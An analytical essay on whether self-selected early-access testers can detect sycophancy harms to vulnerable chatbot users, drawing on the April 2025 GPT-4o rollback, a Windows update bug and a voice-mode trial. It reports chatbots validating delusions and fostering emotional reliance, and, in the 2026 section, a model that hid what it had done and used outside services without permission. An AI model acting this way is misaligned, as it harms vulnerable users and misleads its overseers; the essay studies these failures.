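# Can self-selected early-access testers reveal harms that fall on vulnerable users?

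## What early-access testers are asked to show, and who volunteers

Early-access testing lets some people use a product before its general release. Software companies have long done this through alpha and beta testing, and AI companies now do it with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an opt-in early-access group, the testers are volunteers. Such a group is well placed to find faults that anyone might run into. It is less clear how well it can reveal harms that fall mainly on people who are isolated, distressed, prone to delusion or very young, because the group may include few or none of them.

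The problem is sharpest with sycophancy, meaning unwarranted agreement, flattery or validation by a model. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several definitions, starting with Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". A popular later definition covers only answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, widened it again to include affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. Under this definition, a model is sycophantic if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and it answers "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user while contradicting them. They found that replies from 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

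Much sycophancy is only a nuisance, and many of the users whose comments appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found the flattery irritating rather than harmful. It becomes serious when the chatbot moves from comforting users to confirming what they believe. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models built around users' well-being, describes people who told a chatbot they were frightened by what they were experiencing. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation and offered no mundane explanation. Sycophancy can deepen despair too. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had been reinforcing negative emotions and urging impulsive actions after a flattering update that April. It can also feed emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot that displaces other relationships,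 care or obligations. By October 2025, OpenAI was working on psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance as separate areas of safety.

### Who sees a model before release

A company's first testers are usually its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work unattended for very long periods. Limited, monitored use inside the company revealed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. But insiders are sympathetic testers. Game developers interviewed for *Pre-Release Experimentation in Indie Game Development* (2024) often recruited testers among friends and colleagues, and warned that friends and family tend to approve of whatever the company makes.

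Expert testers deliberately look for problems. Some are a company's own model designers, who spend time with a new version and judge how it behaves. Others are red teams, who attack a model to see how it fails. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a call for applications that closed in January 2025, invited outside researchers to build evaluations and demonstrations of high-risk capabilities. In September 2026 the company promised outside groups access to models still in training, but it named no partner and set no terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody picks these testers for being lonely or unwell, and they report their judgement of the model rather than what it was like to live with it.

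Some early-access testers are invited partners. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, a help page from the summer of 2026, restricts the preview to selected organisations and excludes individual consumers and ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, put the number of partners at about 20. Such partners can report a good deal about how the models handle coding but very little about how they affect lonely users.

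After the April 2025 update, OpenAI proposed adding volunteers through an opt-in "alpha" phase for users "interested in giving us direct feedback". This would select for people who want to give feedback.

Finally, in an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users don't have to volunteer, which removes one source of bias, but they still have to use the product while the test is running. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagined a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes about 150 people, and two thirds of them are daily users, compared with half of all users. In general, someone who visits with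 probability *p* each day has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of appearing in a *k*-day test. For someone who opens the product one day in twenty, that is 30% in a one-week test and 51% in a two-week test. With chatbots, this bias could help or hinder the search for harms, because a test may include more of the people who already rely on the product every day but will tend to miss someone who uses it only in a crisis.

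### Four questions for a test group

A company might put any of these questions to an early-access group:

1. Does the harm exist?
2. How common is it?
3. Does the new model cause more of it than the old one?
4. On whom does it fall?

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm exists, even if it comes from an unrepresentative sample. When OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, it deliberately built them around cases that its models were still handling badly, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. One volunteer who slides into a delusion would also be enough to show harm. But if nobody in the group was at risk, finding no harm is almost no evidence that vulnerable users are safe.

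Estimating how often a harm occurs requires more, because the test group must be large and resemble the target population, here everyone who will use the model after release, or the vulnerable people among them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as the newsletter Platformer reported in October 2025. At that rate, a thousand typical testers would include, on average, less than one such person. Both estimates are based on ordinary use of released products, at a scale that no volunteer programme approaches.

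A company can't tell from the rate alone whether the new model is to blame, since some people arrive in distress whatever the software does. It also needs a second group of users who differ only in the version they get, and enough cases in both groups to tell the rates apart. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. If the company randomises within a group of volunteers, the comparison is sound for those volunteers, but it applies to other users only if they would react in the same way.

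The most demanding task is finding out which users are harmed. It takes enough people of each relevant kind on both versions, and some record of who they are. An average can hide the harm. If 99 users in 100 gain one point on a well-being scale and the hundredth loses 99, the average does not change. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) measured how often replies offering emotional validation were unsafe, and found that the risk could differ greatly between users, depending on the model. For open-source models, 73–81% of these replies were unsafe in conversations with delusional users, compared with 28–38% in matched conversations with users who were only distressed. For the two proprietary models, the share stayed below 5% in both.

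### From joining to action

A harm can change a decision about a model only if five things happen in order: a vulnerable person joins the group, they use the model as they would at home and for long enough, it affects them, somebody notices and reports the effect, and somebody at the company acts on the report. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so if each had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, one harm in 32 would change a decision. If the vulnerable person were certain to join, the figure would rise only to one in 16. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show why better recruitment alone may not be enough to fix a test.

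How testers use the model is the easiest step to overlook. Someone who signed up to try a new model may well set it puzzles and never confide in it late at night. Early access may also be too short to reveal some harms. OpenAI conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones, and in May 2026 it described signals of risk that are spread across messages and become clear only over time. One user quoted in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) described watching a friend with existing mental health problems descend into psychosis over several months of use. This second-hand account cannot establish what caused the illness, but it gives a sense of the timescale. Early access can be far shorter. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of organisations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

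Reporting is weak because the people affected often like what is happening. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with a sycophantic model left people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also trusted that model more and rated its answers higher. Outside the laboratory, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations they had flagged for moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received thumbs-up ratings at an above-average rate. A feedback button may therefore record a harm as a success. In several of the reported delusions, family members who read the chats afterwards saw how supportive phrases had become evidence for an account detached from reality. A company that collects reports only from testers will not hear from these relatives.

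A company can also receive a warning from testers and not act on it. Before the April 2025 update, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because user ratings were good.

### Volunteer bias, in a canteen and in beta tests

Suppose the manager of an office canteen wants to know how much sleep the staff will lose if they drink a new, stronger coffee. She offers free cups to anyone who wants to try it and asks them the next day how they slept. The target population is the whole staff of 1,000. A fifth of them are sensitive to caffeine and would lose two hours of sleep, while the others would lose ten minutes. Sensitivity is an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes how strongly a cause affects a person. The average loss across the whole staff would be 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 10 = 32 minutes.

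People who know that coffee keeps them awake mostly decline the offer, so only two of the 50 volunteers are sensitive. The volunteers lose an average of 0.04 × 120 + 0.96 × 10, or a little over 14 minutes of sleep. This is about 18 minutes too low because of volunteer bias, the error that arises when people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. If the manager knows who is sensitive, she can correct the average to 32 minutes by counting each sensitive volunteer five times and each of the others five-sixths of a time. This works only if the two sensitive volunteers resemble the sensitive people who declined, and her estimate for 200 members of staff now depends heavily on how those two slept on one night each.

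Now suppose she serves the coffee only in the mornings, and the firm has a night shift. No night workers could have come, so weighting can't produce an estimate for them. This violates positivity, the condition that every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the group. The transport formula, a more general way to apply an effect measured in one population to another, ordinarily needs positivity for any trait that modifies the effect.

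Volunteers for health studies tend to be more educated and health-conscious than other people and less likely to smoke, according to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. But opt-in groups can also look less healthy than the general population. *Impact of Two Different Recruitment Procedures (Random vs. Volunteer Selection)* compared volunteers with randomly selected people in a COVID-19 antibody study and found that the volunteer group overstated how common infection was. Perhaps people who suspected they had been ill volunteered to find out. Users who are deeply attached to a chatbot might likewise be the first to sign up for its next version, and so be overrepresented in an opt-in group.

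Companies know mostly demographic facts about the people who volunteer to test their software. Of the people who answered a survey of Firefox 4 beta users, 96% were male, more than 75% were under 35 and 71% rated themselves technically advanced. Mozilla's *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) called the sample "far from representative" of Firefox users. In *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (2018), Stavova, Ukrop and colleagues compared about 77,000 beta testers' installations with 499,000 standard ones at the security company ESET and found much smaller differences. The testers were somewhat younger, more often male and more often IT technicians, and they came from different countries, but the researchers judged them reasonably representative of standard users.

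That is encouraging for finding software bugs but reveals little about sycophancy. ESET asked its users about age, education, computer skills and privacy, and Mozilla asked about demographics and browsing, but neither survey asked about loneliness or distress. Only about 7% of the beta testers in each case answered, so the respondents had volunteered twice, first to test and then to take the survey. A company also can't learn who is missing by studying its own testers more closely. *Evaluating selection bias in a population-based cohort study with low baseline participation* makes the general point that researchers usually need information on the people who didn't take part. Mozilla had this problem when fewer than 3% of the Firefox users it asked agreed to share performance data, and it had to look for clues in the few technical details that every browser sends.

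### Vulnerability as a trait and as a state

A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most to be harmed by a given model behaviour, so who counts depends on the harm. Vulnerability can last for years, as with a chronic psychotic illness, or be temporary, as with a bereavement, a run of sleepless nights or a manic episode. Sharma and colleagues based their measure on situations for a related reason, noting that one person may at different times be a prisoner, a millionaire or a patient with a life-threatening diagnosis. They saw signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, but this share of conversations doesn't show how many people are severely vulnerable at some point in a year.

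There is also evidence that vulnerable and ordinary users are less distinct than they seem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes can still spiral into a confident false belief. This can happen when the chatbot favours messages that agree with what the user already thinks, even if it is restricted to stating facts. In the preprint of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded that anyone can be susceptible, because the effects held up when they controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. But they measured a shift in how people judged a quarrel, which does not show that everyone runs the same risk of psychosis.

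Temporary vulnerability poses a problem for opt-in tests that recruitment cannot fix. Someone may join in March in good spirits, use the new model for two weeks and truthfully report that it did them no harm. In October they lose a parent and start talking to the released version every night. A sign-up questionnaire would have correctly rated them as low-risk in March.

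## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the opt-in phase proposed after it

OpenAI proposed its opt-in phase after a GPT-4o update went wrong even though real users had tried it first. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update, released in late April 2025, made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples that users had reported. The model praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth "so clearly and powerfully". Another user said that after an hour's conversation the model was insisting they were a messenger from God. Some of these people were probably provoking the model to see what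 it would do, but someone in the early stages of psychosis could have written the same messages in earnest.

The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published an account of its release tests on 2 May 2025. Later that year, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

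### Four tests and a decision

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards replies that score well. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of its users and gave it fresher data. Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Each change had looked beneficial when the company assessed it separately, but its early diagnosis was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

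Some of the tests, called offline evaluations, ran the model on prepared prompts and involved no users. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of these evaluations tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but it had not yet made their work part of the release process.

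Safety evaluations could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also checked the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. In its account, OpenAI mentions no warning from these evaluations. The company reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, so a personality change in an existing model may not have qualified.

Expert testers also talked to the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that the new version, which staff called HH, did too much to keep conversations going and validated users too extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a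 Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never made it into the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the company had a clearer warning than its own account suggests.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like the update. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success for the team running ChatGPT.

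OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the experts' unease. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It expected people to find the change fairly subtle, but its most vocal users complained at once. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any conversation, to tone down the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

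### Why the A/B test looked good

OpenAI assigned users to the A/B test instead of asking for volunteers, so volunteer bias cannot explain what the test missed. The company has not published how many people took part or for how long, and a short test would tend to miss occasional users. Still, the group probably included vulnerable people. Mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking were among those most at risk, and studies suggest they could make up 5% to 15% of the population. At the lower figure, a test with 2,000 typical users would include about 100 of them.

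So the first step from joining to action, getting vulnerable people into the test, may well have succeeded. These users were also talking to ChatGPT for their own reasons and on their own accounts. That is an advantage over a laboratory test, because OpenAI found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, and a tester with a new account would have none. It is less clear that they used the new version for long enough. Georgetown Law cited a Financial Times report, published earlier that April, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing, but this does not show how long the A/B test of HH lasted.

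The clearest failure was in noticing and reporting the effect. People tend to prefer sycophantic models, so both their ratings and their return visits can make a harm look like a success. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a test, and each normally opens ChatGPT on half of all days. A new version changes nothing for 990 of them, but the other ten become so absorbed that they open it every day and stop seeing their friends. The average rate of return rises from 50% to 50.5%. A larger test would measure this increase more precisely, but it would still look like an improvement.

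The way OpenAI developed the update made this worse. It used thumbs ratings to help train the model and then to help decide whether to release it, so the A/B test was a poor check on whether the training had gone too far in pleasing users. The company was also choosing among several candidates, and picking the one that users liked best and returned to most often would favour any that flattered more. When staff examined HH, the chosen candidate, after its release, they found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

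OpenAI also failed at the last step, acting on the experts' report. In its 2 May account, it promised to treat behavioural issues with deception, reliability or personality, among others, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. That promise addresses what went wrong in April more directly than a new group of testers would.

### The version that OpenAI restored

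ChatGPT remained somewhat sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew HH. OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March that staff called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

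Comparing the two versions gives some idea of what volunteers might catch. HH provoked an outcry and was withdrawn in less than a week. GG had already been in use for about a month, and became the default again. According to the Times, ChatGPT continued during the spring and summer to agree uncritically with some people who used it for many hours every day. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The article does not match each case to a version of the model, and a collection of cases cannot show how many of these crises would have happened anyway. But in some cases the effects lasted for weeks or months, and HH was not available long enough to account for that on its own.

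Some affected users had contacted OpenAI before HH came out. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing deep truths about the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. No one had recruited these people as testers, and they wrote to share something they found wonderful. An opt-in group might well include others like them, but their feedback would also read as praise, and someone at the company would have to recognise it as a warning.

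OpenAI's investigators searched its ordinary traffic for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### What the opt-in phase could add, and what it could make worse

In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised in general terms to let more users test models and give feedback before deployment. In its 2 May account, it proposed the opt-in "alpha" phase, but only "in some cases". It did not say how many people would take part or for how long, what it would ask them, or whether their objections could stop a release.

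The words "in some cases" could exclude the updates that need testing. OpenAI had considered the April update subtle, and a company that reserves its volunteers for major releases might not have asked them to test it. OpenAI said one lesson it learned from the episode was that no launch is small.

An alpha phase would probably have caught HH. The people who complained in April were ChatGPT's most vocal users, and such users would probably sign up for an alpha. There they could have explained what they disliked, whereas the A/B test recorded only ratings and patterns of use. They would not have needed much time, because the absurd replies appeared within a day or two of release. They also would not have needed to be vulnerable themselves. A cheerful volunteer can discover that a model praises everything by asking for its opinion on a silly business idea, and the company can then work out how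 such praise might affect someone with a delusion.

Volunteers might also reveal things they would never think to report, if the company studies their conversations. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside red teamers early access to advanced voice mode, which let people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that these testers thanked the chatbot more often and told it they would miss it when the testing ended. A few affectionate remarks do not amount to emotional reliance, but these came from people whose job was to find faults, and they would have counted as a good result in a satisfaction score.

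An opt-in phase is less likely to catch a subtler kind of sycophancy that most users enjoy. If the volunteers like the model, the company has one more favourable result to set against the doubts of a few experts. Volunteers who are attached to the chatbot could also push the company in the wrong direction. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. Volunteers drawn from this group would have sincerely asked for a warmer model. By mid-October, Altman was ready to accommodate the users who had complained, having announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". That same month, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing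 daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

There is no public sign that OpenAI ran the opt-in phase it proposed, though it could have invited a group of users without announcing it. If it did, there is no public information about who took part. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and that outsiders could not tell whether it had made those fixes.

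OpenAI had previously used the word "alpha" for a different arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus* described how the company tested advanced voice mode on paying subscribers, whom it selected and notified by email and in the app. A company that selects its testers can at least decide whom to include, but choosing only paying subscribers still leaves out everyone who uses the free version.

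### Early access in 2026

The early-access groups that OpenAI described in 2026 were even less like the general public. The organisations in that summer's preview of GPT-5.6 used the models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the API, which developers use to build on a model, rather than in ChatGPT. There was no waitlist or public application, and organisations sent their feedback to an OpenAI account representative. OpenAI said some of them might have had "alpha access" earlier, but it referred them to the same representatives, so alpha access was evidently not the volunteer phase it had proposed for ChatGPT users.

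The preview had a different purpose. OpenAI limited it at the US government's request, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, and the company's own testing focused on misuse. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

Security also determined who got full access to GPT-6 Astra in September. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would have the model's full power.

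Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. For harms to vulnerable users, the assessors' access to OpenAI's monitoring would matter more than their own impressions of the model.

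OpenAI did act on a warning from its own tests in 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex the following month. The model had done badly on alignment tests. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) describes how it tried to hide what it had and had not done during a task and used outside services without asking permission.

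Holding back Astra 6.1 was a better outcome than in April 2025, when OpenAI overrode its experts and had to withdraw the model from the public. But Astra's faults were of a kind that internal testing is suited to finding. If a model claims to have finished a task, testers can check what it did. They can't similarly check whether six months of warm conversation would leave a user more isolated, because that depends on the user's life as well as the model's replies. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argued that a private company should not make that decision. The objection is at least as strong for sycophancy, since the company benefits when users keep coming back.

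### The Windows update that deleted files

In 2018, volunteers found a serious problem in a Microsoft product before its release, and Microsoft released it anyway. Members of the company's Windows Insider programme install unfinished versions of Windows and report faults through an app, the Feedback Hub. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) explains why the company needs them. Windows 10 was running on more than 700 million devices, with 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers, the programs that let Windows control the hardware. No laboratory could reproduce them all. Volunteers use their own machines, which gives Microsoft a variety it could not obtain by itself.

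Microsoft released its October 2018 Windows 10 update on 2 October and paused it within days because some people's files had disappeared. Several Insiders, the volunteers who test Windows before release, had reported the same problem months earlier (BetaNews, *Windows Insiders reported the Windows 10 file deletion problem to Microsoft*). Microsoft gave the finished version to one group of Insiders on 20 September, but the Release Preview group received it only on the day of the public release, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (2018).

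The fault affected people who had redirected a standard folder, such as Documents, to a new location while leaving some files in the old one. After the previous update, users with redirected folders had complained about extra, empty copies of them. Microsoft responded by adding code to remove the copies. Combined with another change, this code deleted the old folders along with any files still inside. As with GPT-4o, the company was trying to give users what they had asked for, and a combination of changes caused the damage.

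Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) gives the rate of reported data loss as 0.01% of installations. At that rate, 700 million devices would produce 70,000 cases. The volunteers may have been unusually likely to find this fault, because it put at risk people who move their folders to a second drive, and such people are probably more common among enthusiasts who install unfinished software than among the general public.

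There are two explanations of why the reports had so little effect. One is that Microsoft's system buried them. Users of the Feedback Hub were supposed to search for an existing report of their problem and vote for it, but few did so in this case. MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle* recounts that a feature meant to group similar reports automatically also failed, so each report looked like an isolated complaint.

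The other explanation comes from unnamed people who spoke to Windows Central for *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*. They said engineers had seen the reports but confused them with an older, harmless problem. Windows sometimes signed people into a temporary account after an update, which made their files seem to have vanished when they were safe in the usual account. Microsoft had already added a message explaining this, so the engineers assumed the new reports needed no further action. Both explanations may be partly right. In either case, the volunteers had been affected, had noticed and had told Microsoft, and the only failure was in how the company handled their reports.

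Microsoft's general indicators showed no problem. Customer service calls had been falling for three years, and the previous update had the best user ratings of any version of Windows 10. Microsoft acknowledged that such a trend "doesn't matter if you happen to be one of the people" with a problem.

On 9 October the company changed its feedback form so that Insiders could indicate how severe a problem was and how much it affected them. This was meant to make the most serious problems stand out even when few people reported them. Windows Central suspected that many testers would exaggerate, but a few false alarms seem worth accepting to catch a fault that destroys people's files.

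An AI company could easily copy this form, and it would help with some harms. A volunteer who received a frightening answer to a question about suicide could mark it as severe, and the report would not have to compete for votes with complaints about formatting. But the form works only for people who know that something bad has happened to them, such as losing ten years of photographs. Someone who believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission will not report a fault.

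Microsoft had also recently begun to use a machine-learning model to choose which devices received an update first, and it withheld the update from any device on which it expected problems. This protects the machines most at risk, but if the update runs smoothly on the others, that is only weak evidence that it is safe for the machines held back. An AI company would have the same problem if it kept distressed people out of early access to protect them.

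## What recruited volunteers have shown about flattering and companionable chatbots

Some people who tested ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024 told it they would miss it. OpenAI looked into these remarks, so the testers had more effect than the Windows Insiders who reported deleted files. The company's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers the model's risks, quotes a similar remark from early testing: "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks appeared harmless but wanted to know what might develop over a longer period.

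According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the voice feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being. Safety researchers at the company worked with a team at MIT to survey users, analyse conversations and run a month-long trial.

### What users reported and how they talked

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues surveyed two groups of people who used advanced voice mode. In November 2024 they showed 11 questions in a pop-up window to power users, who had each ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and to a random sample of voice-mode users. They received 4,076 responses, including 1,743 from power users, and the two groups answered in much the same way. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group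 did.

The groups differed more in how they talked to the chatbot. The researchers used a language model to search more than three million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support. Some cues appeared more than twice as often among power users as in the random sample. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users the team studied closely almost never showed a given cue, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations.

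The survey may have made the groups look so similar because people described themselves as more detached than they were, or because the most attached users ignored the pop-up. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, while voice mode had at first been available only on phones. Phang and colleagues warned that voluntary answers could suffer from selection bias. The answers were still somewhat informative. Among the roughly 400 people whose survey responses the team could compare with their conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend also expressed more affection towards it and sought more support from it.

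### A month with an assigned version of ChatGPT

The conversations could not show whether the chatbot was changing anyone. If a user grows more affectionate over three months, the cause might be the model or something else in the user's life, such as a divorce. To separate the two, the researchers needed to assign people to different versions at random. Phang and colleagues believed that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it, which means such an experiment can only study people who agree to take part. OpenAI's ordinary A/B tests, including the one for HH, don't ask users to opt in.

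Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported the results of the trial. They recruited adults in the United States through CloudResearch, a platform for paid studies, and offered them $100 to finish. Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them one of three versions:

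- text only
- a neutral voice with a professional manner
- an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive

They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything. The three versions and three kinds of conversation made nine groups, with about 109 people in each at the end.

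The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that damages the rest of life). The table shows the main differences at the end of the month, in points on each scale. The first three rows compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. A dash means the team reported no significant difference.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
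|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open conversation | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These differences are all small. A participant's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than anything the researchers assigned. Across the whole trial, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial can't establish whether the chatbot caused these changes, because it had no group that went without one, and the researchers noted that holidays could have had the same effect.

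At ordinary levels of use in the trial, both voices were associated with slightly better outcomes than text. Among people who talked to the chatbot for longer, this advantage faded, and the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's summary, that voice mode made no difference, omits this pattern.

Comparing people who chose a product for themselves can be misleading about the product's effects. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, most of the emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in written ones. But when Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the written conversations had the most emotional content. The trial's daily topics may explain part of this reversal. People who choose to talk aloud to ChatGPT also probably want something different from it than people who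 type.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, across all versions and topics. This finding attracted the most attention, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use beyond the five-minute minimum, so on this question the trial was no better than an observational study.

Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each participant was at the start, which helps but can't account for what happened afterwards. Suppose a participant's partner leaves in the second week, and the participant spends the evenings with ChatGPT and reports being lonelier at the end of the month. That participant would have become lonelier without ChatGPT too, and perhaps more so.

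Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison between versions. People with the engaging voice used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text, so part of its effect was to keep them talking. Comparing only people who spent the same time leaves out that part of the effect. It also means comparing different sorts of people, because someone who spends six minutes a day is ordinary in the engaging-voice group but unusually keen in the text group.

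Among participants who were already emotionally dependent on the chatbot, those with the engaging voice ended up less dependent than those with text. This doesn't establish that a warm voice protects the people most at risk, because the researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, when the voice or text version could already have affected it. The people who scored highly at that point may have differed between the two groups.

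To settle whether heavy use does harm, a trial would have to assign some people to use a chatbot much more than others. Researchers could do this within modest limits, but an ethics board would be very unlikely to let them assign several hours a day to someone they expected to suffer from it.

### Who took part in the trial, and who disappeared

The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the month. People who talk to ChatGPT for many hours every day, as some of those in the Times's cases did, would pass that total within a few days. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use throughout the trial and saw none. The average participant barely exceeded the five-minute minimum, and the "heavy users" were people who did somewhat more than a paid task required.

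Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 counted as finishing. The trial excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, took more than 72 hours to complete a weekly survey, sent too few messages or used the wrong version. These are sensible rules for getting clean data, and most of the other 1,558 people probably just lost interest. But someone who had a breakdown in the third week would also have stopped answering surveys and been excluded, so the results could understate harm. They could also overstate it, if people who disliked the chatbot left early and those who remained were unusually fond of it.

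The participants who finished were 40 years old on average, and about half had full-time jobs. Nobody under 18 could take part, so the trial provides no evidence about children. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner. Those who had used one became more dependent on ChatGPT during the trial, by 0.12 of a point. This result was exploratory and does not show that their earlier use was the cause.

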